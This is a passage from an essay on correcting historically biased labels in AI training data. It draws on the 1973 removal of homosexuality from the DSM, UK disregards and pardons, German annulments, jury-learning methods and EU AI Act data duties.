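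Even so, modern judgment influenced the process, because a current AI model wrote the first thousand example questions and another selected which examples to keep. The earlier model, talkie, has clearer leaks of later information. Levine and colleagues report that it has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a cutoff at the end of 1930. They also used a modern AI model to rate its answers during training, and say that this inevitably shaped its behavior.

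A model without leaks could still misrepresent the period's values. Yakura and colleagues selected twelve contested moral topics, and talkie and a current model took opposite sides on ten. They could compare eight of the topics with old opinion polls, and talkie leaned the same way as the polls on only five. That becomes five of seven if abortion is excluded because the poll question covered specific cases. With so few topics, this is weak evidence either way. TypewriterLM's sources are also narrow, since almost 98 per cent of its text comes from books in Harvard's library collections.

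Although these models could replace ProgressGym's stand-ins for past people, they don't provide a better measure of progress. A more accurate model of 1913 would make it easier to see how values have changed since then, but a developer would still have to decide which changes were improvements.

### Periods of moral decline

Later judgments have sometimes been clearly worse than earlier ones. In 1929 a committee of the German parliament voted to leave the law against sex between men out of a new criminal code. The code never passed, and in 1935 the Nazi government made the law harsher. Convictions rose from under 1,000 a year to more than 8,000. A developer in 1938 who treated the newest verdicts as the best would have relabeled earlier acquittals as mistakes.

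*Buck v. Bell* was also part of a trend. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and many other states had followed by 1927. An algorithm that extended this trend would have predicted more sterilization, and that prediction would have been accurate for some years.

ProgressGym would miss declines like these because each of its steps covers a century. Its model of the 20th century combines the Nazi period with the decades in which Germany repealed the law. Smaller steps would reveal the decline, but the scoring formula would count it as progress until the data included the recovery.

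Someone could still defend a later judgment by pointing to how people reached it. By the time American psychiatrists removed homosexuality from their manual in 1973, they had evidence such as Hooker's, and gay people had challenged them in public. In Germany, Nazi students had looted the main research institute on sexuality in 1933 and burned its library, and the men affected by the 1935 law could not safely object. On this view, the 1973 judgment deserves more trust because it followed better evidence and more open argument, not because it came later.

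This defense satisfies the third premise better than an appeal to dates does, because a developer can check these conditions without first deciding what the answer should be. But the defense still assumes that a judgment is better if the people it affects have had a hearing, which is itself a value that many past courts and hospitals did not share.

### Three uses of an archive

The system's purpose determines how much of this a developer has to settle. A system can use the same archive to predict old decisions, infer present values or learn how values change, and a correction that is right for one use can be wrong for another.

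| Record | Predicting old decisions | Inferring present values | Learning how values change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction on perjured evidence | Keep "guilty" | Change to "guilt not proved" | Keep "guilty" and note the perjury |
| Diagnosis of drapetomania | Keep the diagnosis | Change to "not ill" and add the present judgment of slavery | Keep both judgments with their dates |
| Accurate conviction under a rejected law | Keep "guilty" | Replace with a present judgment, or leave out | Keep both judgments with their dates |
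| *Buck v. Bell* | Keep the ruling | Correct the finding about Buck and replace the judgment about sterilization | Keep the ruling, and record the factual error separately from the change in values |

A system that predicts old decisions should reproduce a conviction based on perjured testimony, because the jury did convict. The developer may correct a clerk's copying error or a wrong date, and may reweight the files if some kinds are missing, but should leave the prejudice in. *TimeCapsule* (2026) makes this argument about a language model trained on 19th-century text. That model closely associates "progress" with "empire" and "dominion", while a modern model associates it with "improvement" and "invention". The paper argues that a Victorian model without the period's racial and imperial assumptions would be useless for studying how those assumptions arose.

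*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) takes the same position on models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. The smaller of two models produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper when given a period phrase about "the Jewish question". The larger one, given the same phrase, invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. The paper treats the prejudice as evidence that the models have learned the language of their sources, and argues that suppressing it would make them less useful for historical research. The invented figures are a reason not to treat the output as a historical record.

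A developer can justify the most label changes when the goal is to infer present values, but the evidence for those changes has to come from the present. The developer can replace the sodomy conviction with "not wrong" if people now judge the conduct that way, which makes the new label a present judgment about an old case. If one decision by the developer changes a thousand labels, they shouldn't be counted as a thousand new pieces of evidence about present values. It would often be simpler to leave the convictions out and ask people directly.

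A system needs both the old and the new judgments to learn how values change, so a developer who changes the old labels to match the new ones removes the evidence of that change. The developer may still correct factual errors, as long as the original label stays in the record. Otherwise, when a robbery conviction is overturned because a witness lied, the system could mistake the correction for a change in attitudes to robbery.

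Reweighting is also justified here if the mix of sources varies over time, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge happens in ProgressGym. If sermons make up much of one century's text and court reports much of the next, religion may appear to decline even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Weighting the kinds of source equally would reduce this problem, except in a century where one kind is missing.

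A system that learns from these changes may also affect later ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how social norms develop when people use AI frequently, and warns that systems aligned to a fixed set of values risk locking those values in. A developer who overwrites every old label with today's answer would produce such a fixed set.

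## Who decides which old labels are wrong

Before anyone can correct an old label, someone has to decide that it is wrong. When psychiatrists and legislators decide this, they usually leave a record, such as a vote or a statute, but a developer can decide it by choosing a setting, perhaps without noticing.

### Decisions hidden in the design of a data set

A developer who trains a system to predict recorded diagnoses accepts the psychiatrists' definition of illness. Predicting days in hospital instead would mean using a different definition. The developer's choice of which groups to compare also limits which biases an audit can find. If the developer compares only Black patients with white patients, a hospital that diagnosed every homosexual patient of either race as mentally ill will pass the audit.

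A fairness constraint adds an assumption that doesn't come from the data. In the competence hearings, a developer who picked equalized odds instead of equal opportunity from a software library would have prevented the model from correcting the examiners' mistakes.

The cut-off date can matter as much. Suppose an archive holds 20 files on homosexual patients for each year from 1950 to 1999, and psychiatrists diagnosed a disorder in 90 per cent of the files through 1973 and in 30 per cent of the later ones.

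| First year included | Files | Files with a diagnosis | Rate that a model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1,000 | 588 | 59% |
| 1965 | 700 | 318 | 45% |
| 1974 | 520 | 156 | 30% |

A developer might start the training data in 1974 only because the older files are handwritten and hard to scan. The model would then learn the modern rate of diagnosis, although nobody on the project had considered whether homosexuality is an illness. Hiring people to relabel the files raises the same problem, because clinicians, former patients and online workers may judge the same file differently.

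### How American psychiatry dropped a diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association made its decision about homosexuality in public. The first edition of its diagnostic manual, in 1952, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015) explains in *Out of DSM* that clinicians had drawn their conclusions from patients who came for treatment, and that some theories rested on studies of prisoners. Homosexual people who were content and out of prison seldom entered the data, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

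Researchers outside psychiatry studied homosexuality in people who were not psychiatric patients. Alfred Kinsey's team surveyed thousands of them and found that homosexual behaviour was much more common than psychiatrists claimed. Clellan Ford and Frank Beach showed that prohibitions on it were not universal and that it also occurred in other animals. Evelyn Hooker found that the homosexual men she studied were as well adjusted as the heterosexual men. According to Drescher, American psychiatrists mostly ignored this work until gay activists brought it to their attention.

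Activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. On a panel at the 1971 meeting, Barbara Gittings and Frank Kameny, the astronomer whom Karpman had certified as not homosexual, described the stigma the diagnosis caused. A year later the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he could have lost work by coming out. Drescher considers gay activism the most significant catalyst for the change.

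Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who worked on the manual, attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists and later drafted the proposal. He reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that nearly all of them regularly involved distress or impaired social functioning, whereas homosexuality often involved neither. Some colleagues replied that homosexuality was still less than optimal. Spitzer answered that by this test racism and religious fanaticism would be disorders too (Zachar and Kendler, 2012, *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*).

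Historians of the decision disagree about the role of the committee responsible for the manual. Drescher writes that the committee accepted Spitzer's reasoning, but Zachar and Kendler write that Spitzer expected it to refuse, bypassed it and won the support of three other committees. On December 15, 1973, the trustees approved the change, with 13 in favour, two abstaining and four absent, according to Time's *An Instant Cure*. They ruled that homosexuality "by itself does not necessarily constitute a psychiatric disorder", as quoted in APA Foundation's *Psychiatric News, Vol. IX, No. 1, January 1974*.

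Psychoanalysts who opposed the ruling collected 234 signatures and forced a referendum, the first on a board decision in the association's 129 years. *Psychiatrists Approve Change on Homosexuals* (Schmeck, 1974) reported in April that the members had upheld the trustees. APA Foundation's *APA Official Ballot for Amendments Referendum* gives 5,854 votes for the trustees' position, 3,810 against and 367 abstentions. The trustees won 58 per cent of the ballots, or 61 per cent excluding abstentions.

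*8 Psychiatrists Are Seeking New Vote on Homosexuality as Mental Illness* (Kihss, 1974) lists 17,910 eligible members, so turnout was about 56 per cent. Opponents later claimed that only a quarter had voted. The trustees' supporters made up about a third of all eligible members.

Kihss also reports a better-founded complaint, about a letter that urged members before the vote to uphold the decision. It was signed by all three candidates for president and two vice presidents. Nothing in the letter showed that the National Gay Task Force had conceived it and raised $3,000 to print and mail it. Eight psychiatrists, led by Charles Socarides, demanded a new referendum, but the result stood. Judd Marmor, who had signed the letter and then won the presidency, said that it expressed the signers' own views but that it would have been more correct for the task force to identify itself.

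### The compromise diagnosis

The 1973 decision only partly removed homosexuality from the manual. The trustees replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose attraction to their own sex distressed them. The third edition, in 1980, renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality the patient did not want. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too, and the association deleted the diagnosis in 1987, but distress about sexual orientation remained as an example under a miscellaneous heading until 2013.

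The World Health Organization (WHO) later took similar steps. In 1990, it dropped homosexuality from its International Classification of Diseases but added "ego-dystonic sexual orientation". A working group reviewed this category and related ones, and *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* (Cochran, Drescher and colleagues, 2014) presents its case for deleting them. The group found no publications about two of the categories and no peer-reviewed reference to ego-dystonic homosexuality after 1995. It also applied the classification's existing rule that conflict with society alone is not a mental disorder, because research linked gay people's higher distress to rejection and discrimination. In 2019, WHO's member states adopted a new edition without these categories.

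A developer who removes every diagnosis of homosexuality made before 1974 will miss a patient diagnosed in 1982. Searching for the word "homosexuality" will find that patient, but not one diagnosed with "sexual orientation disturbance".

### Whether a vote can settle a diagnosis

The trustees would have lost if 1,023 of their supporters had voted the other way, but Hooker's test results would have been the same. This is the best reason to think a vote can't settle whether someone is ill. Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* notes that psychiatry's opponents cited the majority vote against it for decades.

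The vote didn't settle what psychiatrists believed, either. Four years later, a medical journal sent questionnaires to 10,000 members of the association. Time's *Sick Again?* reported that 69 per cent of the first 2,500 to reply thought homosexuality was usually a "pathological adaptation", while 18 per cent disagreed. Early respondents may have had stronger views than the rest, but a value learner that treated the manual as a summary of psychiatrists' opinions could still have been badly wrong.

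Zachar and Kendler defend voting by comparing the decision to the International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote that Pluto was not a planet. Astronomers largely agreed about Pluto's size and orbit, but these facts didn't determine what the word "planet" should mean. Scientists already use procedures much like voting to choose which papers to publish and which projects to fund. Zachar and Kendler think that when the evidence doesn't settle a question and a decision can't wait, well-informed experts should decide by a process their colleagues consider fair.

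They also observe that the losers in both disputes objected less to voting than to who had the authority. Socarides and his allies had themselves demanded the referendum, arguing that it would reflect the scientific consensus. Drescher adds that members voted on whether they favoured or opposed the trustees' decision, and by extension the process behind it, rather than on whether homosexuality was an illness.

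Each answer is right about a different part of the diagnosis. Whether homosexual people are usually distressed or impaired is a question of fact, which a vote can't settle. The requirement that a disorder cause distress or impairment is a standard, which a profession can adopt by voting, though a majority doesn't make it a good one. The main weakness of the comparison with Pluto is that Pluto is unaffected by its classification, whereas gay people were affected by theirs, and most of them had no vote in 1974. Zachar and Kendler point out that being gay is a different experience in a society that regards it as a disorder.

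### Pardons, disregards and annulments

Legislatures have had to decide what to do about convictions under sex laws that they later repealed. The *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012* introduced the disregard in England and Wales. The law treats a person with a disregarded conviction as if they had never committed the offence. Nobody may refuse them a job because of the conviction, and they don't have to mention it when asked about their past.

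The Act requires officials to "delete" the conviction, but for some records this means adding a note that the conviction is disregarded. *The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 (Relevant Official Records)* applies this rule to non-electronic police records, among others. A paper file can therefore contain both the old verdict and the note that cancels it.

People have to apply for a disregard. The activity must have been consensual, anyone else involved must have been at least 16, and the same conduct must no longer be a crime. Until 2023 the scheme covered only a few offences between men. The government then extended it to women and to any repealed offence used against same-sex activity.

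Few people apply. Home Office's *Historical same-sex sexual conviction disregards and pardons, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives these figures for convictions and cautions:

| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 36 | 22 |
| Convictions and cautions considered | 79 | 42 |
| Disregarded | 35 | 19 |
| Refused | 44 | 13 |
| Still in progress | 0 | 10 |

Of the 54 disregards in the two years, 49 were for military offences. Police Professional's *A third of historical gay sex conviction applications rejected* cites an estimate from before the extension that around 16,000 convictions were eligible. A developer who relabeled only the disregarded convictions would leave nearly all the eligible ones unchanged and might infer that the injustice happened mainly in the armed forces. About half of the 57 refusals were for conduct that is still an offence, such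 as sexual activity in a public lavatory, and officials refused another 15 because they could find no record to disregard.

The pardons came under the *Policing and Crime Act 2017*, in provisions the press called the "Turing Law" after the mathematician Alan Turing, whom a court had convicted of gross indecency in 1952. Johnson (2017), in *This is what the Turing Law pardon means*, puts the number of men affected at about 49,000. The Act pardons the dead automatically if they meet conditions similar to those for a disregard, but it pardons a living person only if they receive a disregard.

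This pardon does not affect any conviction or sentence and creates no rights, so for a living person only the disregard has legal effect. Scotland automatically pardoned the living as well as the dead in 2019, but the *Historical Sexual Offences (Pardons and Disregards) (Scotland) Act 2018* also leaves the convictions standing.

Some of the men objected to a pardon. George Montague, who was convicted of gross indecency in 1974, told the BBC in 2016 that accepting one would mean accepting that he had been guilty. He wanted an apology instead, because he thought the state had done wrong.

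A German act that came into force on July 22, 2017 annulled convictions for consensual homosexual acts handed down after May 8, 1945, in both West and East Germany. According to Niederlausitz aktuell, a state justice minister said more than 50,000 men were convicted in that period. No one had to apply for the annulment. MKJFGFI NRW, the equality ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, explains that a man can ask a prosecutor for a certificate of rehabilitation and that the act also covers removing the conviction from the criminal register.

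The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur strafrechtlichen Rehabilitierung* (2017) sets compensation at €3,000 for each annulled judgment and €1,500 for each full or partial year of detention. A man with one conviction who spent 14 months in prison can therefore claim €6,000. People can file claims until July 21, 2027.

The German parliament annulled verdicts from the Nazi period in 2002. But West Germany had kept the Nazi version of the law until 1969, so for 15 years after the annulment, two men convicted under the same wording could have a different legal status depending on the date of the verdict. A Bundestag paper argued that there was no reasonable ground for rehabilitating men convicted before 1945 but not those convicted later. A developer who uses a cut-off date to decide which old labels are wrong can create the same inconsistency.

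Each of these legal instruments resembles an operation on training data:

| Instrument | What happens to the conviction | Closest data operation |
|---|---|---|
| Pardon of 2017 | It stands | Keep the label and attach a present judgment |
| Disregard | The law treats it as if it had never happened | Remove the record from use |
| German annulment | It no longer stands | Change the label |

A pardon keeps the history but leaves the person with a conviction. A disregard protects the person from further harm, but if developers removed the same convictions from their data, a value learner would see less evidence that courts had punished people for consensual sex. An annulment corrects the verdict without finding that the person didn't do what he was convicted of. A developer who changes "guilty" to "innocent" could therefore imply that the court got the facts wrong, and "conviction annulled because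 the law was unjust" would be a more accurate label.

### Whose judgment should count

Psychiatrists have training and evidence that other people lack, and can tell whether a file supports a diagnosis. But they also have professional interests. In 1973 some psychiatrists complained that the committee had no specialists in homosexuality. Zachar and Kendler point out that many of those specialists had a stake in keeping the diagnosis, because they would have lost their field without it.

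Courts and legislatures have legal authority over convictions, and they act publicly under rules that voters can change. But they also created these labels. They correct old verdicts by comparing them with current law, as the English scheme does, so if current law is unjust, the corrections will be too.

The people who received the labels often know things that the record leaves out. Kameny and Gittings could explain what the diagnosis did to people, and Fryer's work as a psychiatrist was evidence against it. But almost anyone would like to lose a damaging label, even an accurate one. In the example of the perjured police officer, all 100 people convicted of robbery might ask to be declared innocent, although only 40 of them are innocent. The people affected also don't always agree. Drescher notes that some early gay organisations accepted the illness model because it seemed better than moral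 condemnation. Many of the people in an old archive are dead and can't be consulted.

A present-day panel or majority has the best claim if the aim is to learn what people value now. But a majority can share the prejudice that produced the label. If the survey was representative, a developer who asked a random panel of psychiatrists in 1977 would have seen most of them restore the diagnosis.

One response is to make the choice of panel explicit, as *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes. Its system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as half women, and the system uses the predicted votes of annotators chosen to match it. In a test on toxic comments, 14 per cent of the classifications changed when practitioners chose their own juries.

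A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators belong to a group that a comment insults. Eighty per cent of them call the comment toxic, as do 30 per cent of the others. Among all annotators the share is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

and the majority label is "not toxic". If the developer draws half the jury from the insulted group, the share becomes

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

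and the label changes, although no annotator has changed their mind.

The method shows whose votes decided a label, but the developer still has to justify choosing half. Defining jurors by sex or race also assumes that members of a group think alike. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead summarises each rater's values in a short text inferred from their previous answers. Grouping raters by these profiles explained their disagreements better than the most predictive demographic groups did. Yet a jury chosen by values needs even more justification, because a developer could pick jurors whose values the developer prefers.

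The developer has the weakest claim to decide which old labels are wrong. Nobody elected the developer, the people in the files may never learn of the decision, and the same correction can spread to every system trained on the data. But the developer can't avoid being involved, because only the developer knows exactly how the system will use a label, and a project can't wait decades for a profession or parliament to act.

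Dividing the work among several groups would make sense. Clinicians or courts with access to the evidence could review findings of fact. If the aim is to reproduce an official standard, the body responsible for that standard should say what it is. If the aim is to learn present values, a panel that includes people who have lived under the label should judge the old cases, and people who have lived under the label should also be able to ask for a review. The developer would then decide which of these uses the system serves and publish that decision. People would still disagree about who belongs on the panel, but no single group would settle every part of the question.

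### What European law requires of developers

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers part of this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, courts and medical devices. Their developers must document where their data came from, how they labeled and cleaned it, and what they assume the data measures. They must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent and reduce them.

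These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A value learner outside the high-risk categories would not fall under Article 10.

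The Act does not settle who decides that an old label is wrong. It requires data to be as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose, but an accurate conviction under a law that has since been rejected counts as an error only if it is judged by a different standard. The Act's requirement to state what the data is supposed to measure is more useful here, because a developer would have to write down whether "disorder" means an illness or a psychiatrist's opinion in 1950.

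As adopted in 2024, Article 10 also lets developers use sensitive information, such as a person's health or sexual orientation, to find and correct bias when no other data would be enough. They must delete that information once they have corrected the bias. Deleting it protects privacy but could make the correction harder for a later reviewer to check.

EU data protection law gives living people the right to correct inaccurate personal data and to complete it with a statement of their own. The right to add a statement may be more useful to someone with an old diagnosis. A hospital can reply that its record is accurate because a doctor did make the diagnosis, but the patient can still ask it to add that the profession has since abandoned the category.

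### Procedures that opponents can share

People who disagree about who should have the final say can still agree on how that person should act. Socarides and Marmor were on opposite sides in 1974, yet both thought that voters should have known who sent the letter. The equivalent for training data is to state who made each correction, why, and on what evidence. *The weight of harm* criticises a journal for not explaining a decision this way. The journal did not retract a 1974 paper on treating a boy for "deviant" gender behaviour, but issued a statement of concern. In it, the journal said that the evidence did not meet the criteria for retraction, but not what evidence would have.

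Developers should keep the original label visible to reviewers, even if the system never trains on it. Montague could object to being pardoned because the law was explicit that his conviction stood. If a developer overwrites a diagnosis, neither the patient nor a defender of the old standard can see what changed. If publishing the original label would expose someone, the developer can restrict access to it.

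Those affected also need a way to contest a decision. In England and Wales, someone whose application for a disregard fails can ask the High Court for permission to appeal, according to Unlock, a charity for people with convictions. The Home Office reports that no appeals succeeded in the two years to March 2026, so a right to appeal isn't guaranteed to help. People whose old labels appear in a data set should be able to ask for a correction, and anyone who thinks a correction has falsified history should be able to challenge it.

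Finally, a correction has to be reversible. The psychiatrists who replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance" in 1973 thought they had found a reasonable compromise, but their successors removed the last version of that diagnosis in 1987. A developer who changes labels today may be making a similar compromise. Keeping the original labels lets the developer undo the change in the data, but the developer also needs a list of the systems trained on each version to know which ones to retrain.
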